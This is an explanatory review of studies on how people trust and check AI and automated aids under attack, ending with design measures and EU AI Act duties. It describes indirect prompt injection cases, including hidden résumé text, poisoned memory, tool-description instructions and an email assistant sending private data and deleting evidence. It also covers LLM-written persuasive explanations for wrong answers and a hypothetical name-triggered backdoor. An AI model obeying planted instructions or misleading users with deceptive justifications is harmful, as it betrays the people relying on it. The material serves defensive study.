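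A user's best protection is to check important decisions however well the aid has done before, but a long accurate record makes checking seem unnecessary. The check must also be able to reveal the error. Participants in Lu and colleagues' study reacted most to errors about birds they knew, and an attacker could make an error harder to recognise by adding a persuasive explanation.

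## False explanations and compromised AI assistants

A person who cannot check an answer can still examine the reasons for it. AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text, can give fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. An *adversarial explanation* is a convincing justification that an attacker adds to a wrong output so that people accept it. The attacker could alter the model or the software that displays its text, or simply hide a sentence in a document that the assistant will read.

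### Trust in the reasons for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan, who argued that visible errors limit an attack, have also studied explanations that hide errors. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), they showed 205 adults 40 multiple-choice exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The LLM Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the explanations, under instructions to persuade people that the answer was correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating: the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

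To a sample question about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, the AI answers "upward movement of the epiglottis". Its explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid that covers the airway, and cites a physiology textbook. But a lid comes down to cover an opening, and the epiglottis folds downwards. A reader who likes the comparison may not notice that it contradicts the answer.

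Fan and colleagues measure the effect with a *trust miscalibration gap*. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is

ΔT(q, s) = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation.

The benign explanation supports the right answer. Someone who could always tell right answers from wrong ones, and used the whole scale, would rate their trust in wrong answers at 1 and in right answers at 7, giving a gap of 1 − 7 = −6. A gap of 0 means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

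| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

Participants cited the explanation for about 65% of their ratings, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. People who cited their own knowledge distinguished the two much better because they trusted right answers more. They trusted wrong answers about as much as the others did (4.47 compared with 4.53). Some of them gave wrong answers very low ratings, while others must have been confident of something false.

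The gap of −0.06 understates how well people could tell wrong answers from right ones. People who recognised an error would often have cited their own knowledge as the reason for their rating, which removed that rating from the first row. The ratings left in that row came mostly from people who had nothing to compare the explanation with. Across all ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.37 points lower than right ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

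The experiment also cannot show how much trust the explanations created, because every answer came with an explanation. Participants rated their trust but made no decision that depended on it, so the results concern trust more than reliance.

### Which explanations, questions and people

The gap varied far more between kinds of question than between reasons for trust, apart from people's own knowledge.

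| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Law and social sciences | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology and medicine | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
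| Business | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

On hard questions, and in medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the AI when they doubt their own ability, and that a false answer is easier to present as established fact in some subjects. The questions may also have contributed. An exam question is often hard because one of its wrong options looks right, as with the epiglottis, so people may have needed little persuasion to accept it.

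Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone worked better than flattery or sympathy. The highest-ranked style, with a gap of +0.91, combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone and visual emphasis such as tables or bold type. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations are most persuasive when they resemble an expert's.

Their ranking of complete styles is weak evidence for this. Seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two layouts make 126 combinations, and participants gave only 1,880 ratings of right answers, or about 15 each. Styles based on equations and proofs appeared only in mathematics and logic, where there were 162 such ratings for 42 combinations, fewer than four each. These styles take all of the bottom ten places and five of the top ten, as one would expect if very few ratings decided their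 position. The separate comparisons of evidence and tone are more reliable because they use many more ratings.

Younger and less educated participants were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap was −0.14 among people aged 18 to 24 and about −0.5 or −0.6 in most older groups. It was −0.19 for people with some college education and −0.59 for those with a master's degree. Age and education probably overlap, since 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and few people that young have a master's degree. The gap of −1.07 for people aged 65 or over is based on five participants.

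Fan and colleagues also describe people who began with strong trust in AI as especially vulnerable. This group rated wrong answers higher than any other group did, at 4.61, but rated right answers 5.78, so their gap of −1.17 was among the best in the study. People who strongly distrusted AI had a gap near zero because they trusted right and wrong answers equally little. A gap near zero can therefore indicate either misuse or disuse, and the two averages are needed to tell which.

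### Explanations that help people catch errors

Explanations can also expose a mistake, since the argument for a wrong answer often has a flaw that people couldn't see from the answer alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 people, including one group that saw no explanation. Participants had finished high school and judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to university entrance questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Few of them could solve the questions themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

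The table gives the results. The acceptance of wrong answers and the sensitivity d′ are calculated from the published rates. As before, a d′ of 0 means guessing.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.46 |
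| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.58 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were persuasive but uninformative. Their figures only partly support this. A one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right answers by more, so their judgments were slightly better than those of people who saw no explanation. The full reasoning led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments did.

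The advantage of two-sided arguments is that they made people accept fewer wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong answer could do serious harm. Even this result is uncertain, because the improvement in correct judgments over no explanation, 6.6 points, is about 1.3 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of 2. Fan and colleagues also cite work by Khan that supports showing both sides, in which people identified errors on subjects beyond their expertise by reading a debate between two LLMs.

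An attack may remove these benefits. The wrong answers in this experiment were a model's own mistakes, and nobody had selected the explanations to deceive. An attacker can generate many explanations and keep one with no visible flaw, much as Fan and colleagues discarded the explanations that scored lowest for trust. An attacker who controls the display can also deliberately weaken the argument against the answer.

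Palod and colleagues mention an experiment by Kim in which showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers, but in the study by Fan and colleagues, citations raised trust. One difference is whether people could look up the sources. Fan's survey page displayed a warning whenever a participant left it, and the researchers excluded people who left more than five times. When people can't open a citation, it only signals authority, and an attacker can make one up.

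### Persuasion in conversation

An assistant that talks with its user can answer objections and try another argument when the first one fails. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on such conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about science, facts, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The questions were hard, and people in an earlier test had scored 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

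Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The table shows how often they persuaded participants, depending on whether the participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Participants learned the right answer | Consistently right adviser | Consistently wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Participants' reliance on the bad adviser started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. The conversations alone did not reduce it, and Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive when there is no feedback. Late or missing feedback therefore helps an attacker, as it does with falsified scans.

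These results conflict with Fan's on flattery. Jones and colleagues found flattery more often than any other tactic in successful conversations, whereas Fan's participants trusted flattering explanations less than neutral ones. Flattery may work better in a conversation, where the adviser can tailor it to what the person has just written. Advisers may also have flattered people more when those people were already agreeing.

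The models in Fan's and Palod's experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with debating champions, professional canvassers and others in almost 19,000 conversations. On a 100-point scale, AI changed people's attitudes by 5.9 points more than canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with canvassers who had raised money for that charity before raised it by 7 pence.

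AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not they were accurate. People hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

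Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions and donations, which often have no correct answer, and their participants were not using the AI as a decision aid, so the results do not show how often a modern assistant could talk a doctor or an engineer into a wrong decision. But they suggest that experiments with older models underestimate how persuasive an adversarial explanation can be. AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that decline offers little protection to someone who has to decide at the end of the conversation.

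### Planted text and memory

An attacker can influence an assistant without access to its software. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to compare offers from three suppliers, and one supplier has added a line of white text on a white page, telling any AI system to describe this offer as the most reliable. The manager cannot see the line, but the assistant reads it and may recommend that supplier, with reasons drawn from the visible parts of the offer.

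This can happen because the assistant receives the manager's request, the documents and the descriptions of its software tools as one long text. It cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions from its user and which are only material to read. Security researchers call the attack *indirect prompt injection*.

Many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations or search saved documents before they answer. If an attacker's false statement gets into those notes or documents, the assistant can retrieve it weeks later in a task unrelated to the original document. The manager would see only the new answer, and might have deleted the supplier's offer long before.

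Asking the assistant whether it is sure gives little protection, because it would reread the same text. A second assistant that reads the same document may make the same mistake, which would be another common-mode failure.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built nine realistic tasks around compromised assistants. For six of the attacks, the last column of the table gives a check that could expose the attack. That column is not from their study.

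| Task | What the researchers planted | Result | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a job candidate | Invisible text in a résumé | The assistant overstates one candidate's qualifications | Reading the visible résumé |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | The patient's risk looks dangerously high | Adding up the answers by hand |
| Research a question | Instructions on a web page | The assistant stops searching and invents its sources | Opening the sources |
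| Add software to a project | A false guide among saved documents | The assistant recommends a malicious package | Finding the official package independently |
| Choose transport | An instruction in a tool's description | A competitor's fare appears $10 higher | Asking the competitor for its price |
| Answer email | Instructions in a message | The assistant sends private data and deletes the evidence | Examining the mail server's records |

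Some of these checks are much harder than others. Anyone can add up the answers in a short questionnaire, but a traveller who has only the assistant's list of fares cannot tell that one is $10 too high. Some participants may have missed an attack because they lacked the information to detect it.

The researchers staged all the attacks, so the study shows how people respond to a compromised assistant, not how common such attacks are. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In tests before the study, the attacks succeeded in 98.9% of attempts on GPT-4o and at least 93.3% on each of five other models. Newer models may resist them better.

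### What users of compromised assistants noticed

The 303 participants each completed three of the nine tasks. Most were well educated, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. In a questionnaire, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. According to the abstract, only 8.6% of them perceived the attacks, but this figure should be interpreted with caution.

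It counts answers of "Yes" or "Unsure", and only in the group that received the weakest warning. It also appears to count tasks instead of people. The results list 183 people in that group, and no whole number of them makes 8.6%, since 15 would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. With three tasks each, they completed 549 tasks, and

47 / 549 = 8.6%.

The same method reproduces the rate for the whole study. The other two groups had 60 people each and rates of 20% and 25%, or 36 and 45 tasks out of 180. The total is 47 + 36 + 45 = 128 out of 909 tasks, the 14.1% that Li and colleagues report. Another of their tables lists 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having perceived an attack.

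Far fewer people understood what had happened, and someone with only a vague suspicion has little idea where to check. In the group with the weakest warning, participants correctly described the attack only 2.7% of the time.

Every task contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Someone who answered "Unsure" after every task would have scored perfectly. The main results also measure only what people noticed, not how many hired the wrong candidate or installed the malicious package.

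Li and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to participants concentrating on the task. One participant said he was "more focused on solving problems" than on risk alerts. Others checked the first few results and trusted the rest, or assumed that an assistant that worked well was also safe. These accounts are plausible and resemble earlier findings on automation bias, but they come from comments participants made afterwards.

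People who reported low trust in the assistant's output during a task noticed something unusual 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. But noticing a problem would itself lower trust, so this difference does not show that distrust makes people more observant. Participants' confidence in their ability to spot AI errors, rated before the tasks, made no significant difference to whether they noticed.

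Li and colleagues also claim that experts were more vulnerable, because among participants given the weakest warning, technical professionals noticed something in 6.8% of tasks (14 of 207) and other people in 9.6% (33 of 342). The difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The figures do suggest that technical knowledge gave little protection. Li and colleagues point out that their experts came mainly from IT, and that specialists in medicine or finance might behave differently.

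### Warnings and interruptions

The three groups received different warnings. The first saw a single notice at the start, which only 24% remembered seeing. The second saw an icon and a short reminder beside every reply. The third saw a dialog box when the assistant produced suspicious output and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something unusual |
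|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Interruption | 25.0% |

The interruption also seems to have raised the share of people who correctly described the attack from 2.7% to 17.2%. It helped most when the result was easy to check. The share who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% with cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% with web research. For the transport and email tasks, where checking was difficult or needed outside information, that share reached only 15%. About 20 people performed each task with the interruption, so 15% is about three people.

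The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which weakens these comparisons. According to its description of the method, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results list 183, 60 and 60. The increase from 8.6% to 25% is too large to dismiss, but without knowing how the groups were formed, readers cannot be sure that the warnings caused all of it.

The researchers knew when an attack was taking place, so they could time the interruption to match it. A real product would need a detector to recognise suspicious output, and the detector would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless replies. Even when the dialog box appeared at the right moment, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks. An attacker who controlled the assistant's display might also be able to suppress the box.

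The warnings falsely reassured some participants, who took them as a sign that the system was protecting them. Participants who missed the attacks often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more, especially if they had seen reminders or interruptions. The third group found the experience the most pleasant, and Li and colleagues argue from this that people welcomed the interruptions. But the highest rating, 4.59 out of 5, came from the people in that group who had noticed nothing, while those who had noticed something gave it 3.96.

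The study did not measure how much time the interruptions took, or whether people would start dismissing them after a month of false alarms. Participants received the same hourly pay whatever they decided, and nobody lost a patient's trust or a company's money by accepting a false result. Higher stakes might make people check more, but they might also come with a heavier workload, which made Daly's warned operators rely more on an aid they distrusted.

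## Designing aids that people can rely on during an attack

Even well-timed warnings often fail, so designers can't depend on users to notice an attack. They need to build aids that limit the effect of false data and help people adjust their reliance when the aid becomes more or less reliable.

The aim is reliance that follows the aid's present condition, which may mean lower trust. The driver with the navigation app shows why this differs from trusting the app more or less in general. Her app is right on 95% of mornings when intact and 20% when compromised, she is right on 80% alone, and the chance of compromise is 10%. Write r for the share of mornings on which she follows an intact app and s for the share on which she follows a compromised one. Following an intact app gains her 15 points and following a compromised one loses her 60, so her expected accuracy is

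0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 × r − 0.10 × 0.60 × s = 0.80 + 0.135r − 0.06s.

| Follows an intact app | Follows a compromised app | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 83.75% |
| 100% | 50% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 93.5% |

A general warning that halves her reliance on the app, whether or not it is compromised, leaves her worse off than if she had never doubted it. But a measure that halves her reliance only when the app is compromised gains her three points.

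Engineers can give users some, but not all, of what they need to tell whether an aid's information has been corrupted. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that US defence research concentrated on building trust into systems through features such as robustness and explanations. They consider these features necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on the person and the situation.

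### Fusion that tolerates false readings

The way an aid combines its sources determines how much damage a few false ones can do. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a ship and report 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 30 and 30 kilometres, and the last two are false. The mean is 90 / 5 = 18 kilometres, which is far from every reading. The median, the middle reading when they are sorted by size, is 10.1. If the adversary raised the false readings to 300, the mean would rise to 126, but the median would stay at 10.1.

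The median has this property whenever honest readings are in the majority. Suppose the adversary has corrupted at most f of n readings, where n is odd and at least 2f + 1. At least (n + 1) / 2 readings, counting the median itself, lie at or above the median. That is at least f + 1 readings, so at least one is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest reading lies at or below the median. The median therefore stays within the range of the honest readings, however extreme the false ones are.

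Taking the median of five sensors withstands two false readings but not three. If the true readings are 9.9 and 10.0 and the three false ones are all 30, the median is 30.

The median can fall within the range of the uncorrupted readings and still be wrong. If the three uncorrupted sensors had read 8, 10 and 12, two false readings of 30 would have moved the median from 10 to 12. The more the uncorrupted readings differ, the further the adversary can move the median. The median is also less precise than the mean when there is no attack. For five sensors with normally distributed errors, its typical error is about 20% larger.

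The most serious weakness is a shared upstream source. Suppose a ship's software takes the median of five positions, three from satellite receivers, one from radar and one from bearings on a lighthouse. A single spoofer can corrupt all three receivers, and their false positions will determine the median even though the other two are correct. The designer should treat the three receivers as one source, which leaves three sources and protection against one corrupted source. Dead reckoning that starts from a satellite position should count as part of that same source. To choose n correctly, a designer needs a map of information dependencies like the one the Buffalo engineers drew for military fusion.

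The aid should also show the readings that are far from the median. An operator who sees only "10.1 kilometres" doesn't know that two of the five sensors gave very different readings and that one more false reading would change the answer. The two outliers may even be correct, if they come from the only sensors with a clear view of the ship.

### Signed and traceable data

Taking a median requires several sources, but a radiologist may have only one recent scan of a patient. A digital signature can protect a single source. The scanner uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the image, and anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the code belongs to that image. If an intruder changes even one pixel while the image is being sent to the archive, the verification fails.

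Data are traceable if each later step also signs a record of what it received, what it did and what it passed on. An investigator can then find the step where a false value appeared and work out which other decisions depended on it.

A valid signature proves that the data came from the holder of the key and have not changed since they were signed, but the data can still be false.

| What went wrong | Does the signature verify? | What could expose the problem |
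|---|---|---|
| An intruder added a tumour after the scanner signed the image | No | The failed verification |
| Malicious software altered the image before the scanner signed it | Yes | A biopsy or a scan on another machine |
| An intruder stole the key and signed a forgery | Yes | Signs of the theft |
| An intruder resent last year's genuine scan | Yes | A date inside the signed data |
| An intruder deleted the scan | There is nothing to verify | A gap in signed serial numbers |
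| Staff filed the scan under the wrong name before signing | Yes | Comparison with the patient's earlier scans |

Signatures also do not protect against deception that happens before information reaches the sensor. A signed report of the bombs on the Pas de Calais would have misled the Germans as much as an unsigned one. A supplier who hides instructions for AI assistants in an offer can sign that offer too. Traceability would help somewhat here, because the manager could see that the assistant's recommendation rests on the supplier's own document.

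Verification can also fail for harmless reasons, such as an expired key or a program that converts images to another format. If such faults affect 50 images out of 10,000 and an intruder alters another, 50 of the 51 failures will be harmless. Staff who learn this may start accepting images that fail.

### What an attack alert should ask people to do

Failed signatures, disagreeing sensors and programs that detect tampering can all trigger an alert. Whether an alert deserves attention depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose that attacks occur in 1% of cases and that a detector catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. Out of 10,000 cases,

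- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 9,900 are not attacks, and the detector raises 495 false alarms.

An alert is therefore right in 95 of 590 cases, or about 16%. The table shows how this share changes with the frequency of attacks for the same detector.

| Share of cases with an attack | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |

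A designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alerts to be right at the 1% frequency. An organisation can instead run the detector on fewer cases, such as only those that a break-in could have affected.

An alert that is right 16% of the time should prompt the user to check the aid rather than abandon it. If the alert concerned the navigation app, the driver would expect 0.95 − 0.75 × 0.16 = 83% accuracy from following the app, compared with 80% from ignoring it. A check that revealed the app's state would raise her accuracy to 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.16, or nearly 93%.

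When an aid asks a person to verify its information, it should name a check that the person can carry out without relying on the suspect source. For example, a navigation aid could ask an officer to "take bearings on two landmarks before the next turn," which could expose a false position, rather than warn only that "position may be unreliable" and leave him to work out what to do next. When nobody can check in time, the operator can postpone actions that are hard to undo, such as surgery or a missile launch, if waiting is safe.

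A second detector can do some of the checking. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about 90 of the 95 true alerts and 25 of the 495 false ones. When both detectors raise an alert, they are right about 78% of the time, and the driver should stop following the app until she knows more. However, if both must agree, they catch only 90% of attacks. If both examine the same corrupted record, the second adds much less than this calculation suggests.

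The checking time per attack caught also depends on the base rate of attacks. If each check takes two minutes, checking 590 alerts takes almost 20 hours, or about 12 minutes for each attack caught. If attacks occurred in only 0.1% of cases, that would rise to about 107 minutes. A hospital might accept that for a cancer diagnosis, but an operator handling hundreds of routine messages could not.

An adversary can trigger false alerts until staff ignore them. Telling people that about one alert in six has been right may help them keep checking after several false alarms, because five in a row won't surprise them. A sudden rise in alerts is worth investigating, even if each one looks false.

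### Explanations and confidence on the display

Designers often hope that people will rely on an aid more appropriately if it explains itself. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, using a simplified naval task with 126 people recruited online. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by approaching it or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of all the ships' moves were random, so participants had to watch several moves to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour. They could make up to 35 moves before naming both.

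Participants completed eight trials alone, 16 with an aid and two more alone. From the sixth move on, the aid highlighted the ship that seemed most likely to be hostile, and it was right 87% of the time. For half of the participants, it also gave a reason, such as that ship 2 had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

The aid raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%. The explanation had little further effect.

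| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 | Yes |
| Agreement with the aid overall | 86% | 88% | No |
| Agreement when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% | No |
| Moves before answering | 15.1 | 16.5 | No |

The two groups were also about equally accurate with the aid, so the explanation raised trust without helping people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Participants paused longer when the explanation first appeared, which suggests they read it. Patton and colleagues suggest that it didn't help because people could already recognise a ship's behaviour once the aid had pointed to it, or because the task left them too little attention to use the explanation.

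Across both groups, people agreed with the aid in 71% of the trials where it was wrong. Patton and colleagues conclude that they did not follow it blindly, because 71% is lower than the aid's accuracy of 87%. It is more informative to compare agreement with wrong and right recommendations. Overall agreement was 87%, so agreement with right recommendations, x, satisfies

0.87x + 0.13 × 0.71 = 0.87,

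which gives about 89%. People did distinguish between right and wrong recommendations, but an adversary would still have misled them most of the time.

Part of the gap between the aid's 87% and the participants' 75% may come from the scoring, because participants had to name both the ship and its behaviour, while the aid highlighted only a ship. When participants chose the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time. If that rate held in the aided trials, they chose the right ship about 81% of the time. The aid made only ordinary errors, whereas in an attack it might have calculated its explanation from the same false data as its recommendation, and the two would have agreed.

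The wording of a recommendation can affect whether people accept it, even when its content doesn't change. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting security alerts in a simulated operations centre with help from an AI tool, some of whose recommendations were deliberately misleading. Participants accepted assertive recommendations more often than cautious ones, including some who had previously been sceptical. After a long run of confident recommendations, people began accepting them automatically sooner, while varied confidence encouraged them to think.

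Some participants accepted more and more of the tool's advice and spent less time on it. Others encountered an early error and kept overruling the tool even after it had improved. Malamas and Koutras attribute this difference to the early experience, but they also write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so the tool behaved identically for both groups. The groups may have differed in whether they noticed the error or in how sceptical they were from the start. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or any significance tests with these results, and not all the participants were professional analysts, so the findings are best treated as hypotheses.

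Studies of advice under risk give another reason to observe what people do as well as ask about their trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* reviews six such studies. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's reliance on an AI fell less than their trust ratings after it made errors. In one by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk reduced people's stated trust in an AI, relative to a human adviser, more than it reduced their reliance. None of the six studies formally measured calibration, so they do not show whether people's reliance matched the aid's accuracy over time.

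The review recommends testing displays that show uncertainty and prompts that make people consider disagreement. The confidence a display shows should vary with the evidence, since users learn nothing from a level that never changes. But an aid working from corrupted data can show high confidence in a wrong answer, and an attacker who controls the screen can choose the wording the user sees.

A display could do more by letting users query what the aid's conclusions depend on. Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier in a partly unmanned convoy who needs to ask what the system would do if it met an obstacle. During an attack, a user could usefully ask what the aid would conclude without a particular source. In the false bomber example, removing the northern radar would make the track disappear, and the commander would see that no other source supported the track. None of the experiments above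 tested such a display.

### Rehearsed fallback

A person who stops relying on an aid must be able to manage without it. In the naval study, people were less accurate in the last two trials, after the aid was removed, than in the eight trials before they had it, even though they knew in advance that they would lose it. Accuracy in the last two trials was 39% among people who had seen no explanations and 50% among those who had, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence is limited because each person completed only two trials after losing the aid.

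One possible cause is that participants kept to the shorter searches that had been sufficient with the aid. They made about 16 moves per trial with the aid and 17 in the two trials after it was gone, but averaged 20 over all the unaided trials. Those who made more moves were generally more accurate. If so, a team that rehearses without its aid should practise the pace of manual work as well as the method.

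Practicing without the aid on real cases lowers accuracy in those cases. Suppose that people are right 75% of the time with the aid and 50% without it. If they work without it in one of every 20 cases where it is available, their average accuracy in such cases falls by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 percentage points. Suppose also that regular practice prevents a five-point drop in accuracy when the aid is unavailable. The practice would then raise overall accuracy only if the aid were unavailable in more than 20% of cases. Recorded or simulated cases are better for practice because mistakes in them harm nobody.

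A good fallback also makes an attack less rewarding. An adversary who frightens the driver away from an intact app lowers her accuracy by 15 points. If practice raised her own accuracy to 88%, she would lose only seven points. She could also be more cautious, because she should then stop following the app when the chance of compromise reaches about 9%, instead of 20%.

The fallback must not depend on the same information sources as the aid. For example, a second archive does not protect a hospital from corrupted images if it copies every image from the first. A crew can often keep using most of the aid by removing only the suspect source, such as the satellite receiver, and continuing with radar and bearings. Teams should decide before an attack who may order this change, since an operator who has to argue for it in an emergency may wait too long.

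### Restoring reliance after recovery

After engineers replace a corrupted program or clean its data, people need to start relying on the aid again. Its earlier performance is a poor guide to its current reliability, because the errors came from the compromised system and the successes before the attack do not show that the repair worked.

Test cases with known answers provide new evidence about an aid's error rate. An aid with a 5% error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting 60 independent cases right in a row. Sixty correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 correct answers in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 5%.

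This reasoning applies only to errors that occur as often in the tests as in normal use. If an adversary left a backdoor that responds to one patient's name, the aid could still pass all 300 tests. The engineers should therefore also test the inputs that failed during the attack, along with small variations of them, and look for the cause of the failure directly.

People who have gone back to working without the aid may not notice that it has improved. The aid can run in the background and record its answers, but show them only after the person has decided, so that any remaining fault cannot influence the decision. Comparing its answers and the person's with confirmed outcomes would show whether the aid is performing well again. This takes longer when outcomes emerge slowly, as in cancer screening.

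The risk review summarises work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw in which people did not regain trust simply by reversing the way they had lost it. They may need different information from what first persuaded them to trust the aid, such as an explanation of the failure. Some users also blame a failure on a temporary external cause, so they may keep relying on the aid for too long. A useful notice that an aid has been repaired would state which part was corrupted, how it was repaired and tested, and what remains uncertain. The notice should reach operators through a channel that the attacker could not have used, because an attacker could resume the attack by falsely announcing that the aid is safe again.

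### A simulated team with planted test tasks

In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) combined several of these measures in a simulation. A command centre sends unmanned vehicles to photograph objects, an AI model identifies the objects, and a human analyst helps when the model is unsure. The vehicles, attacks and analyst are all simulated, so the results do not show how real people would behave.

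The command centre mixes *bait tasks*, whose answers it already knows, with the ordinary work. It sends a vehicle to photograph a planted object, gives the AI a false detection, or shows the analyst an image that others have already identified. Software in the command centre also keeps a "trust" score for each member, which is a record of performance rather than a person's belief. With C for the number of tasks on which a member agreed with the consensus, N for all its tasks and t for time, the score is

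(C + 10) / (N + 10) × e^(−0.001t).

If the score falls below 0.3, the member receives a bait task. Passing resets the score to 1. If the member fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst, while spare members take over.

Wan and colleagues compared four versions of the team. The table shows their results when team members were easiest to compromise and the attack rate was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

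| Version | Successful missions |
|---|---|
| Shared information, recovery and bait tasks | Over 80% |
| Shared information and recovery | About 60% |
| Recovery only | About 20% |
| No defences | About 10% |

Shared information made the largest difference. It allowed several vehicles to photograph the same object, but in the versions without it, the AI also could not ask the analyst for help, so the simulation does not separate the two effects. Bait tasks added about 20 points. Even in the best version, vehicles were compromised about 65% of the time, and that version cost around 50% more than having no defences.

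Wan and colleagues give three different success rates for the full system at the highest attack rate with the standard vulnerabilities: about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion. All three are far above the success rate without defences, which is below 10%, but the discrepancy makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

The scoring formula would also be slow to expose a careful adversary. If t increases by 1 with each task, a new member that disagreed with the consensus every time would receive its first bait task only after 23 tasks. A member that disagreed on one task in ten would wait about 1,100 tasks, until the passage of time alone had lowered its score enough. If it recognised the bait and answered correctly, its score would return to 1.

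Bait tasks can also get honest people replaced. An analyst who identifies 95% of images correctly will fail one bait task in 20 and be replaced after the first failure. The simulation also assumes that the command centre is secure and that attacks succeed at fixed rates of 30% against vehicles, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. Wan and colleagues plan to study adversaries who adapt and to test the system with real vehicles and people.

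### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these aims into legal duties for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment, education and regulated products. The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

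*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out the rules on human oversight. The system's provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

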